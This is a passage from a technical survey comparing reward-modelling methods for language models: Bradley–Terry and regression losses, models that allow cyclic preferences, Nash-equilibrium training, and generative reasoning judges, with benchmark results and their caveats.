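The labels may also help explain the difference from Skywork's result. Skywork's pairs mostly compared the best of five answers with the worst, so they probably contained few labeling errors, and the Bradley–Terry models did well in the simulations when errors were few. The two teams also trained very different networks. Sun and colleagues computed the text features once with a 2-billion-parameter model, froze them and trained only a small network on top. The Skywork team fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter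 model, which can learn new features during training. A loss that works well on fixed features may work badly when training also changes the features.

Picking the best of 500 answers also tests a reward model differently from RewardBench, which uses pairs. If a reward model ranks 499 answers correctly but gives a terrible one the top score, best-of-500 sampling returns the terrible answer, while accuracy on a benchmark of pairs would barely drop. Conversely, misordering the 400 worst answers among themselves would lower pairwise accuracy but wouldn't change which answer best-of-500 sampling returns.

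In the same study, the choice of pairs had a large effect whatever the loss. The researchers scored ten answers per prompt and built one dataset from the two middle-ranked answers and another from the best and the worst. Reward models trained on the middle-ranked pairs were often of little use. Comparing answers to different prompts largely solved this problem, because such answers differ more in quality. The simulated judge could compare a recipe with a legal explanation because it already had a score for each, but people would need to agree on what such a comparison means.

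### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

A regression reward model learns from ratings. If a person rates an answer 3 out of 4 for helpfulness, the loss is the squared difference between 3 and the model's prediction. This method is difficult to compare with Bradley–Terry because most datasets contain only ratings or only preferences. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) collected both for the same answers.

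Three to five annotators usually judged each pair. They first rated both answers from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including helpfulness, and then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. Their preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. Annotators may have tried to be consistent with the ratings they had just given. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed an overall preference in 45.5% of cases, so the comparisons added information.

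Wang and colleagues tested three losses on the preferences. Let m be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

- Plain: −log σ(z)
- Margin: −log σ(z − m)
- Scaled: −m log σ(z)

The margin loss requires a wider score gap when the preference is stronger. If an annotator calls an answer much better and the model already scores it 1 point higher, the plain loss is 0.31, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. Training with the margin loss therefore keeps widening the gap substantially on a pair that the model already ranks correctly. If the model instead scores the better answer 3 points lower, the plain loss is 3.05, the margin loss is 6.00 and the scaled loss is 9.15. The scaled loss thus gives serious mistakes more relative weight than the margin loss does.

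Scaling also changes what the scores mean, because it counts a "much better" as three votes. Suppose six of ten judges find the first answer slightly better and four find the second much better. The plain loss puts the first answer ahead by ln(6/4), or 0.41. The scaled loss counts 6 votes for the first answer and 12 for the second, which puts the second ahead by ln 2, or 0.69. A developer who uses the scaled loss is choosing to let strong preferences outweigh a majority.

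The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with each loss. They then did the same starting from the regression model, which had been trained on helpfulness ratings. The table gives overall RewardBench scores.

| Training method | Starting from Llama | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
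| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |
| Scaled, then ExPO | – | 94.1 |

The researchers built the best model in three steps. They trained the regression model on ratings, continued training it on preferences with the scaled loss, and then applied ExPO, which extends the change in the network's weights between the first and second steps further in the same direction. They tried a range of factors for this extension and chose 1.52. The model's score of 94.1 was the highest on the public leaderboard on 1 October 2024.

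The second step helped because the preferences contained new information. When that step instead used preference pairs converted from the original ratings, the score was 92.9, slightly below the regression model's 93.0. Reversing the steps, so that regression came after Bradley–Terry training, gave a score of only 92.2, perhaps because Bradley–Terry scores can lie far outside the 0 to 4 range of the ratings.

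Wang and colleagues conclude that regression and Bradley–Terry are about equally good if the loss uses the strength of the preference, and their scores of 93.0 for regression and 92.7 for Bradley–Terry support this. The version of Bradley–Terry that most developers use, which ignores strength, scored lower, at 91.5.

They also used RewardBench to choose which models to report. For each method they tried three learning rates, tested up to four saved versions of the model, and published the best result. This makes all the scores somewhat too high and small differences hard to interpret. When they removed 42 prompts that partly matched RewardBench prompts, the top score of 93.7 fell to 93.3. If such a small change to the data can move the score by 0.4, a lead of 0.3 is weak evidence that one method is better. The plain loss trails regression by a more substantial 1.5, but that result still comes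 from one language model and fewer than 7,000 training pairs.

### Ties and degrees of preference

In this study, Wang and colleagues did not let annotators call two answers equally good, because they wanted them to look harder for differences. Ties appeared anyway when the researchers averaged the three most similar judgements and rounded the result. If two annotators find the first answer slightly better and one finds the second slightly better, the average rounds to zero. Ties made up 22% of cases, and the researchers discarded them all.

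The discarded cases contain information about the size of the gap. A two-to-one split suggests a Bradley–Terry gap of about ln 2, or 0.69, whereas unanimous pairs put no upper limit on it. The researchers also removed the 10% of cases with the widest disagreement. Putting those back lowered the RewardBench score from 93.7 to 92.7. But RewardBench has one correct answer per task, so it doesn't measure whether a model has learned how divided people are.

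Statisticians have had a way to keep ties since 1967, when P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added a threshold t to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j − t)

P(j beats i) = σ(r_j − r_i − t)

The remaining probability is the chance of a tie. If t is 0.5 and the scores are equal, each answer wins 38% of the time and they tie 24% of the time. A tie then counts as evidence that the scores are close.

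The same idea extends to degrees of preference. Suppose there are separate thresholds of 1, 2 and 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better". The probability that a judge calls the first answer at least slightly better is σ(z − 1), where z is now its score minus the second answer's. The probability of exactly "slightly better" is what remains after subtracting the stronger verdicts:

P(slightly better) = σ(z − 1) − σ(z − 2)

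The probability of a "slightly better" verdict is about 24% at a gap of 1.5 but only 3% at a gap of 5, so that verdict is a reason to narrow a gap of 5.

The margin loss uses only the first term, −log σ(z − 1). It treats "slightly better" as "at least slightly better", so a gap of 5 gives almost no loss, and nothing in the objective shrinks the gap. This may be one reason why the margin version did no better than the plain loss when both started from Llama. Regression avoids the problem because it penalizes predictions that are too high as much as those that are too low. Ratings can also represent ties, since two answers can both get a 3.

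### Regression on forty smaller models

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, using 40 chat models with between 0.5 and 10 billion parameters. They trained each model once by regression on the HelpSteer2 ratings and once on the preferences with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. Regression averaged 75.6 on RewardBench, against 62.6 for Bradley–Terry, and scored higher for 37 of the 40 models. The paper also reports that Bradley–Terry training was much less stable and overfitted more.

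The researchers tried ten learning rates for each method and chose the final version by its accuracy on separate validation data rather than on RewardBench, which made the comparison fairer. They also used validation data to choose weights for the five qualities that the regression models predicted.

But the Bradley–Terry scores are so low that the training seems to have failed in many cases. Guessing gives 50%, and Falcon3 10B, the largest model, scored 57.7%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 68.7%, but it scored 92.5% when trained with the same loss on Skywork's 80,000 pairs. So the loss works well on a model of this size with suitable data and settings.

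The amount of training may explain part of the difference. The Bradley–Terry models were trained for one pass over fewer than 7,000 pairs in batches of 64, or about 106 weight updates. The regression models were trained for two passes over roughly 20,000 rated answers, or about 625 updates. Their data also included answers from tied pairs, which the preference data left out. More passes might not have helped the Bradley–Terry models, because Wang and colleagues found that a second pass over the preference data caused overfitting.

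Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks for stronger models and may disappear at 70 billion parameters, which would agree with the near-tie in the earlier study. Their scores give this limited support, because the average gap was 13 points, and the two strong models they cite fell on either side of it, with 10.4 for Qwen2.5 7B but 15.8 for Gemma 2 9B. The safest reading is that with a few thousand pairs and a small model, ratings are a more reliable source of scores than preferences. The study provides little evidence about results with 80,000 pairs.

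### Training on both at once

Most developers have many preference pairs and few detailed ratings. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains one network with two outputs on both kinds of data. One output gives a single score and is trained on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The other predicts ratings for several qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, and is trained by regression. The total loss is the sum of the two outputs' losses. Both outputs use the same internal representation of the answer, so what the network learns from ratings can also improve the single score.

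With Gemma 2B and 40,000 preference pairs, the plain Bradley–Terry model scored 64.2 on RewardBench. Adding the rating output during training raised the single score's accuracy to 71.0, and the developer can ignore the ratings afterwards. With 400,000 pairs and a larger set of ratings by GPT, the same addition raised accuracy from 68.2 to 72.8.

Adding preference pairs also improved the ratings. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained only on HelpSteer2 ratings scored 66.0, and adding 40,000 preference pairs raised the score of its rating output to 79.9. The Gemma model trained only on ratings scored even lower, at 55.8, well below the plain Bradley–Terry model. This is the opposite of the pattern in the 40-model study, but the Bradley–Terry model had more data here, so this comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

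Zhang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions joint training gives more accurate scores than training either output alone. One condition is that people tend to choose the answers with high ratings, which is reasonable for helpfulness but less obvious for a quality such as complexity. The experiments can't fully separate the benefit of the second loss from the benefit of more labels, because the joint model was trained on two datasets and each baseline on one. The test with converted ratings in *HelpSteer2-Preference* suggests that the labels matter, because a second stage of training the model on information already in its training data brought no improvement.

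The same experiments included two small changes to the plain loss. Adding a margin raised the Gemma model's score by about two points with both datasets. Label smoothing raised it by 2.4 points with 400,000 pairs but lowered it by 3.1 with 40,000, so its effect with one dataset did not predict its effect with the other.

### From benchmark scores to trained policies

A better score on RewardBench matters only if it leads to better answers from the policy. The benchmark's labels seem mostly sound. Ahrabian and colleagues took 50 tasks that their ten best models most often got wrong and asked three doctoral students to judge each one. The students' majority choice matched the benchmark's label 98% of the time.

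Some of the labels still favour particular models. On Chat Hard, Skywork's reward model beat Wang and colleagues' best model by 5.7 points. They found that the lead was at most 2.2 points on tasks labelled by people, but 10.8 to 19.2 points on tasks labelled by GPT-4. Skywork's training data included about 8,500 pairs labelled by GPT-4, so its model may have learned GPT-4's labelling preferences. This bias could be larger than most of the differences between losses.

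Benchmarks can also rank the same models differently. RM-Bench, a newer test than RewardBench, focuses on subtle errors and on whether style biases a reward model's scores. Zhang and colleagues tested two jointly trained Mistral models on both benchmarks. The one trained on more data scored slightly higher on RewardBench (80.7 against 79.9) and slightly lower on RM-Bench (62.6 against 64.4).

Wang and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training policies with DPO versions of the plain, margin and scaled losses and comparing their answers. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the policies scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, each with an uncertainty of about 3 points. On AlpacaEval, another test of general helpfulness, they scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0, with a standard error of about 1.7. The scaled loss had led by 1.2 points on RewardBench, but it had no clear advantage here. DPO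 calculates scores differently from a separate reward model, so ordinary RLHF might still show a difference between the losses.

A large improvement in a reward model can help. Wang and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using their 94.1 model and an older regression model that had scored 88.8. The first policy scored 58.6 on Arena Hard and the second 49.3, compared with 55.7 before training. The two reward models differed in data and base model as well as loss, and only the first policy had a second round of training. When they kept the better reward model but replaced PPO with another algorithm, REINFORCE, the score rose from 58.6 to 85.0, a much larger difference than the 9.3 points between the two PPO policies. GPT-4 models judged all these answers, so the scores don't directly measure what people prefer.

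Zhang and colleagues looked for over-optimisation instead. They trained policies on several reward models and judged the answers with a separate "gold" reward model trained on much more data. With the plain Bradley–Terry model, the reward the policy was trained on kept rising, while the gold score rose slowly and then fell. With the jointly trained model, the gold score rose throughout. GRM, a rival method that adds a text-writing task to reward training, had also beaten the plain loss on RewardBench, by up to 5 points with 40,000 pairs, but its gold score rose quickly and then fell.

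The next test used prompts unlike those in the reward models' training data. With Gemma 2B, GRM's gold score rose during PPO but fell in best-of-n sampling as n grew towards 405, so whether a reward model helps can depend on the optimization method. The gold model is also a reward model trained on human preferences, and it may share some weaknesses with the models it is used to evaluate.

### Better for which purpose

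In their closing remarks, Liu and colleagues claim only that the Bradley–Terry loss is the most effective "in our setting". The setting includes what a developer plans to do with the scores. A developer filtering a large collection of answers may want to keep everything above a fixed standard. A regression score of 3 out of 4 means the same for every prompt, at least if the annotators applied the scale consistently. The best Bradley–Terry model from Wang and colleagues gave RewardBench answers scores between −33.5 and 2.7, and an answer scored −15 was as likely to be the better one as the worse one. Scores from such a model can be used to pick the best of ten answers to a prompt, but not to determine whether any of them is good enough.

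Training time and the available labels also affect the choice. Wang and colleagues needed 8 hours on an eight-GPU machine to train a Bradley–Terry model and 24 hours to train a regression model. Regression also needs ratings, which a developer with a large archive of preference pairs may not have. Bradley–Terry is a sensible choice for such a developer because its loss is simple and it comes within half a point of the closest alternatives, even if it isn't the most accurate.

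This is a weaker sense of "outperforms" than the one in *Skywork-Reward*. The plain loss works well with clean pairs and a strong base model, and slight changes to it rarely bring a dependable gain. Adding information it leaves out, such as ratings or preference strength, has brought larger gains in some experiments. None of these studies shows that people prefer answers from a policy trained with the plain loss over answers from one trained on the same data with another loss. RewardBench scores can't settle that question or show whether people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

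## Preference models that compare answers directly or reason before judging

Suppose judges prefer answer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. The Bradley–Terry model fits these preferences best by giving all three answers the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair. If the judges compare each pair 100 times, A wins 70 times against B and 30 times against C, or 100 of its 200 comparisons. Equal scores predict the same total for A, and likewise for B and C, so training does not move the scores apart.

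More data would not bring the average loss below 0.69, the same as for guessing, while a model that predicted the true percentages would reach 0.61. Changing the loss function would not help either, because every method in the previous section also gives each answer one fixed score.

Raheja and Pochhi write that cycles occur when different attributes decide different comparisons. For example, among three explanations of a tax rule, A might be more accurate than B, B clearer than C, and C much shorter than A. A judge who reacts to the most obvious difference in each pair will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A group can also produce a cycle when none of its members has one, as the next section explains.

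### Answers as arrows

In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, a paper at the 2025 machine learning conference ICML, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the score with a short list of numbers. They call the result the General Preference Model (GPM). In its simplest version, the network gives each answer i two numbers, a_i and b_i, which one can draw as an arrow from the centre of a page. The log odds that a judge prefers i to j are

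s(i over j) = a_i b_j − b_i a_j

and the probability is σ(s), as before. Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of s, a property that mathematicians call antisymmetry. The probabilities for the two answers therefore always add up to 1, and an answer compared with itself gets exactly 50%. If b is 1 for every answer, the formula becomes a_i − a_j, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

To see how arrows can represent a cycle, suppose they all have length 1 and that θ is the angle at which each one points. The formula then becomes

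s(i over j) = sin(θ_j − θ_i)

Let A point at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°. The turns from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A are all 120°. The sine of 120° is 0.87, so the model predicts about 70% for A over B, B over C and C over A.

Longer lists work like several such drawings, with their log odds added together. A separate part of the network sets how much each drawing counts, based on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for an even number of answers, lists with as many numbers as there are answers can represent any combination of pairwise probabilities between 0 and 1. Their experiments used lists of two to eight numbers.

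The researchers tested GPM on preference cycles they built from UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction-following. In each cycle, the first answer beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, because a different quality decides each pair. GPM predicted every preference correctly in all four resulting datasets, while Bradley–Terry models were right between 50.0% and 62.9% of the time.

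The paper compares the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing, which is a little harsh. When preferences among three answers form a cycle, a ranking can get at most two of the three pairs right, so no scoring model could exceed 66.7% accuracy. Three of the four Bradley–Terry results came within about five points of that limit. The datasets were small, with 216 to 363 examples each, and the researchers trained for 50 passes and measured accuracy on the training data. The experiment confirms that GPM can represent cycles, but not that it can predict new ones or that people produce them often.

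### Gains on data with few cycles

GPM also did better on ordinary data. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on Skywork's roughly 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison for *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, with the same two language models and a version of the same data, but tested on the newer RewardBench 2. There a reward model has to pick the best of four answers. They added a hybrid that combines an ordinary score with GPM's product:

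s(i over j) = r_i − r_j + (GPM's antisymmetric product)

The ranges in the table cover the different list lengths that each team tried.

| Language model and test | Bradley–Terry | GPM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, RewardBench | 74.9 | 80.3–82.3 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | 90.6 | 91.4–91.9 | – |
| Gemma 2B, RewardBench 2 | 55.9 | 55.3–56.4 | 57.1–57.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench 2 | 70.1 | 69.7–70.1 | 70.7–71.0 |

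Cycles probably explain very little of these gains. Each RewardBench task is a single pair, which can't form a cycle, so a scoring model could in principle get every task right. The training data also had few cycles, because most of Skywork's labels came from another reward model's scores, which can't produce cycles.

GPM also differs from the baseline in other ways that could affect its scores, such as having more outputs, fixing the length of its arrows and rescaling the log odds during training. Zhang and colleagues varied some of these details in 16 versions of the 8B model. The scores averaged 91.0, less than half a point above the Bradley–Terry baseline. They ranged from 90.2 to 91.9, and three were below the baseline. The baseline may also have been weak. In the experiments on 40 base models described earlier, a Bradley–Terry version of the same Llama model trained on Skywork's pairs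 scored 92.5, higher than any GPM version.

The hybrid has a better theoretical argument behind it. Suppose an answer D beats A, B and C, which form a cycle. In the two-number version of GPM, an answer beats those whose arrows lie within the next half-turn anticlockwise. The arrows of A, B and C point all round the centre, so no half-turn contains all three, and no arrow for D can beat them all. Longer lists of numbers can represent D, but Huang and colleagues proved that for any fixed length, there is some cycle for which GPM can't represent an answer that beats every member. The hybrid can represent such an answer by giving it a high score.

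The hybrid's gains over Bradley–Terry are modest, at 1.7 points for the smaller model and 0.85 for the larger. Huang and colleagues emphasise the Ties category, which tests whether a model can separate several equally good answers from wrong ones. Scores in that category move in steps of about 0.98 points, which implies 102 prompts, and the larger hybrid leads by one prompt. Removing the fixed arrow length from one version of the larger hybrid raised its average by 0.58 points, so choices that have little to do with cycles can change the result by about as much as the hybrid's advantage. The researchers also found that the part of the network intended for cycles seemed to have learned some ordinary ranking. Representing cycles may still help, but measuring the benefit would require collecting repeated human judgements of all three pairs in many sets of three answers, then testing the models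 on those judgements.

### Training against an opponent

If answers have no scores, the policy needs a new goal. Huang and colleagues credit Munos and colleagues, who proposed Nash learning from human feedback in 2023, with introducing the one that most later work uses. The policy plays against a rival policy. Both answer the same prompt and a preference model picks the winner, so the policy's win rate is

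P(π beats π') = Σ π(y) π'(y') P(y beats y')

where the sum runs over every pair of answers. The goal is to find the policy whose win rate against its most dangerous rival is as high as possible:

max over π of [ min over π' of P(π beats π') ]

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy. An equilibrium strategy in such a game guarantees a player at least the value of the game against any opponent (*Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, 2026). The two policies have identical positions, so the value here is a 50% win rate. In the cycle at the start of this section, the equilibrium policy gives A, B and C each a third of the time. A policy that always gave A would lose to C 70% of the time.

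The equilibrium can differ sharply from a ranking. Suppose judges prefer A to B 80% of the time, B to C 70% and C to A 60%. A has the highest average win rate and B and C tie, so Bradley–Terry ranks A first and the other two tied for second. The equilibrium gives A 33% of the time, B 17% and C 50%. C gets the largest share because it beats A, which would otherwise dominate, and A keeps a third because it beats B heavily.

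The equilibrium is the safer choice if the developer worries that another company could study the policy and train a rival to beat it. But a person asking about a tax rule usually sees only one answer, so a guarantee against rivals means little to them. The policy's answer to the same question also now varies at random.

Nash learning also makes no fundamental difference when preferences contain no cycle. If one answer beats every other, even by 51% to 49%, the equilibrium is to give that answer every time. There is always such an answer when choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and one answer has the highest score. With a KL penalty, the model can still give other answers some of the time, as in ordinary RLHF.

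### Making the game settle down

Developers can't solve the game exactly for a language model, so they approach the equilibrium in rounds. In self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), a widely used method that Huang and colleagues describe, the policy generates several answers to each prompt and a preference model compares them. This gives an estimate of each answer's win rate against the current policy π_t. The ideal update is then

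π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t(y) e^(η P(y beats π_t))

where η sets the size of the step and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The win rate in the exponent is a Borda count, measured against the policy's own answers and recalculated every round.

When preferences form a cycle, this procedure may give A too often, and C then gains because it beats A. Once C is common, B gains, and then A again. The shares keep circling the equilibrium, although their average over many rounds approaches it. The convergence proofs in both papers on GPM and its hybrid apply only to this average policy. Using the average policy would require storing the network from every round and picking one at random for each answer. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) describes averaging as cumbersome for neural networks, and in practice developers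 want to release the network from the last round.

Some later algorithms therefore make the final policy converge. According to *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026), they do so by penalizing each update for moving away from the current policy, in addition to the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. The usual penalty pulls the policy toward the reference model, and the added one keeps each step small so that the policy doesn't overshoot.

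Theorists have also studied how many comparisons this takes. If each player sees only whether it won, the guaranteed error of the final strategy shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence* shows that if each player also sees the opponent's move, halving the error takes only four times as many. Preference training always has this information because it records both answers. But the theorems concern games with a fixed list of moves, and a language model has an enormous number of possible answers.

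In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, most of the practical benefit came without modelling cyclic preferences. They trained Llama 3 8B for three rounds of SPPO, using either a Bradley–Terry model or GPM to compare answers. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained models' answers with its own on AlpacaEval. The table shows results for the policies trained with the 8B preference models.

| Preference model | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average length |
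|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 23.3% | 23.1% | 1,959 |
| Bradley–Terry | 40.9% | 42.6% | 1,948 |
| GPM | 41.6% | 39.5% | 2,385 |

GPM's small lead disappears after the adjustment for length. Huang and colleagues report a better result for their hybrid, with which Gemma 2 9B reached a length-adjusted win rate of 52.2%, against 48.8% with a Bradley–Terry model. But they also changed the training algorithm so that it relied more on the scores at first and introduced the cyclic part gradually. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the 3.4-point difference came from the preference model.

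### Judges that write before they decide

A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write. It writes a critique or a chain of reasoning, then scores one answer or chooses between two. It can therefore work through a calculation or trace a program before deciding, whereas an ordinary reward model, often called a scalar model, must produce its score in a single pass through the network.

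A preference model that takes two answers as input together can represent cyclic preferences, because its predictions for different pairs don't have to be consistent with each other. It can also be inconsistent in a less useful way. Zhang and colleagues point out that the order of the answers affects such a model's prediction, even after training on randomly ordered pairs. Running the model on each pair in both orders reduces the problem but doubles the computation.

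The most informative comparison of the two types comes from Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), who trained both on the same human judgements for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. This successor to HelpSteer2-Preference has more than 40,000 pairs of answers, each judged three to five times. The judgements came from over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Annotators for the science questions needed a relevant degree, and those for code needed software engineering experience. The researchers trained the Bradley–Terry models with the scaled loss, which gives stronger preferences more weight, and used reinforcement learning to train the generative models to write a critique and then a score.

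The models were tested on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer. The last column of each group averages the scores from 32 separate critiques.

| Training data | RM-Bench: Bradley–Terry | Generative | Generative, 32 votes | JudgeBench: Bradley–Terry | Generative | Generative, 32 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of HelpSteer3 | 78.5 | 82.7 | 84.0 | 68.9 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
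| English part | 79.9 | 82.8 | 84.1 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 77.1 |
| Multilingual part | 82.4 | 84.2 | 85.5 | 69.4 | 72.3 | 76.3 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 68.6 | 72.0 | 75.7 |

With a single critique, the generative model did better in seven of the eight comparisons, by 1.8 to 6.2 points. Its advantage on RM-Bench came entirely from mathematics and code. With all the data, it led by 8.7 points in mathematics and 8.9 in code, but was level in chat and 0.8 points behind in safety. With the multilingual data, the Bradley–Terry model led by 9 points in chat. Reasoning therefore helped most where an answer can be checked, and brought no clear gain on questions of tone, clarity and tact, where comparisons matter most to developers.

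The Bradley–Terry and generative models were trained on matching data but started from different language models. The Bradley–Terry models started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Wang and colleagues first tried to build the generative models from it too, but failed and switched to a 49-billion-parameter model that had already been trained to reason. Some of the generative models' lead in mathematics and code may come from that earlier training. The failed attempt also suggests that writing a critique helps only when the language model is already good at reasoning.

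Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this mismatch in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* by training one model to pick the better of two answers either immediately or after reasoning. They trained the immediate verdicts with a loss of the Bradley–Terry form, applied to the probabilities of the words "A" and "B". With Qwen3 8B and 20,000 training examples, the immediate verdicts averaged 77.6 across RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and the reasoned ones averaged 84.2. This is one of the clearest results in favour of reasoning, although even the immediate verdict comes from reading both answers together, whereas an ordinary reward model scores each answer separately.

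A scalar model can make up most of the difference with more data. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2, built on the same Qwen3 8B, averaged 83.2. It scores each answer in a single pass, but its developers trained it on about 20 million labels, a thousand times as many as Wu and colleagues used. It scored higher than the reasoning judge on RewardBench and JudgeBench and 5.6 points lower on RM-Bench. A developer can therefore improve accuracy by collecting more labels once or by using more computation for every judgment.

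Wu and colleagues' final system reasons only when its immediate verdict is uncertain. It averaged 84.3 and generated 22.5% fewer tokens than a judge that always reasons. The reduction was 39% on RewardBench but only 6% on JudgeBench, where few verdicts are easy.

### Reasoning inside the Bradley–Terry formula

Reinforcement learning usually gives a reasoning judge a reward of 1 if it picks the answer people preferred and 0 if it doesn't. In *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, Feng, He and colleagues (2026) argue that this discards what made the older method reliable. Their method, BTPO, keeps the Bradley–Terry formula and changes only where the answers' strengths come from.

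The judge reads one answer, writes some thoughts about it and then faces a question such as "Is this response good?" The probability that it would reply "Yes" depends on what it has just written, so the researchers average over several sets of thoughts. This average, p, is the answer's strength, and the formula is the original one that Zermelo used for chess players:

P(y_1 beats y_2) = p_1 / (p_1 + p_2)

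Suppose four sets of thoughts about the preferred answer lead to "Yes" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, and four about the rejected answer lead to "Yes" with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The averages are 0.8 and 0.2, so the predicted preference is 80%. As with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, the strength of the training push is one minus this prediction, or 0.2. BTPO divides the push among the sets of thoughts in proportion to their probabilities of "Yes". The most lenient set about the rejected answer, with a probability of 0.4, receives half of the push against that answer because the four probabilities add up to 0.8. The judge learns both to give the rejected answer a lower score and to avoid the kind of reasoning that favored it.

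Feng and colleagues compared the methods on four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the same preference pairs for each. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four models. They raised any result below 50% to 50%, because such results usually came from badly formatted verdicts.

| Method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction-following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
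| Bradley–Terry, no reasoning | 67.9 | 59.5 | 79.6 |
| BTPO | 70.4 | 61.4 | 84.7 |
| Standard reinforcement learning, two answers together | 63.6 | 51.7 | 51.0 |
| Standard reinforcement learning, one answer at a time | 57.2 | 50.0 | 52.7 |

BTPO beat the plain Bradley–Terry model in all 12 comparisons. Some of the leads are smaller than the sampling error of a test with 800 to 1,000 pairs, but chance alone is unlikely to have put BTPO ahead every time. The paper gives two different figures for one of the models on two of the tests, and BTPO is ahead with either figure. BTPO's largest average gain was again in mathematics.

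The plain model's lead over the standard reasoning judges is more surprising, given the results with HelpSteer3. The difference is probably due to the judges' starting point. Feng and colleagues used small models with no prior training in how to judge, and many of them hardly learned the task. Wu and colleagues saw something similar when they skipped the stage that trains immediate verdicts. Their 4B judge then often failed to reach a verdict and scored 55.1 on JudgeBench, compared with 69.4 when they included that stage.

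BTPO's training worked well only with the weighting that the Bradley–Terry formula supplies, which depends on the predicted probability for each pair. Giving every pair the same weight lowered one model's accuracy in mathematics from 81.6% to 62.1%. The judge's thoughts were useful only after training. Adding thoughts from an untrained judge to an ordinary Bradley–Terry model changed its accuracy by less than a point on all three tests.

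### The price of judging 64 answers

A scalar reward model can rank 64 answers to a prompt by scoring each one once. Judging every pair takes 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 comparisons, or 4,032 if each pair is judged in both orders. Each comparison also takes more computing if the judge reasons first. Wang and colleagues estimate that a generative judgement takes more than 100 times as much computing as a scalar score, so the 2,016 comparisons would take over 3,000 times as much as the 64 scores. Averaging 32 votes per comparison would multiply that by 32.

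A developer who only wants the best of 64 answers can run a knockout tournament, which takes 63 comparisons. But one wrong verdict eliminates the best answer, so if it wins each comparison 80% of the time, it survives all six rounds only 26% of the time. When preferences form a cycle, the winner may depend on how the answers are paired.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) ranks attempts at software tasks using a schedule based on Swiss-system chess tournaments, in which no player is eliminated. For 64 attempts, it runs eight rounds of at most 32 comparisons each, or 256 in total, which is 87% fewer than comparing every pair. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts, with a penalty that keeps an undefeated attempt's score finite. The final scores can't represent a cycle in the judge's verdicts.

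Having the judge reason about one answer at a time, as BTPO does, also reduces computation. *IRPM* (2026) trains a generative model of this kind from preference pairs to reduce the compute needed for pairwise judging during reinforcement learning.

| Method | Judgements for 64 answers | Reasoning before each | Final result can include cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar Bradley–Terry model | 64 | No | No |
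| General Preference Model | 64, plus simple arithmetic for each pair | No | Yes |
| Reasoning judge, one answer at a time | 64 | Yes | No |
| Reasoning judge, Swiss schedule with Bradley–Terry fit | Up to 256 | Yes | No |
| Reasoning judge, every pair | 2,016 | Yes | Yes |

GPM takes almost no extra compute to run, so the main argument against it is that its benefits on ordinary data are small and uncertain. The evidence for reasoning before judging is stronger, especially for mathematics and code, and the extra compute is manageable when a developer is choosing among a few important answers. It is less practical for policy training, where 10,000 prompts with 64 answers each require 640,000 scalar scores, or about 20 million comparisons if a judge reads every pair.

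Wang and colleagues considered their generative models much less practical for training policies and used the Bradley–Terry models instead. Their results are a reason not to give up too much practicality for a higher benchmark score. The multilingual Bradley–Terry model scored 2.5 points higher than the English one on RM-Bench, but the policy trained with it scored 69.8 on Arena Hard, compared with 87.0 for the policy trained with the English model.

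## What a single score recovers when people disagree

A network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss produces scores whether or not people's choices follow the formula. If judges want different things, the scores reflect how often each answer wins in a particular set of comparisons. The answer that wins most often may not be the one most people prefer, or the one that would benefit people most on average.

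### When comparison data fit the formula

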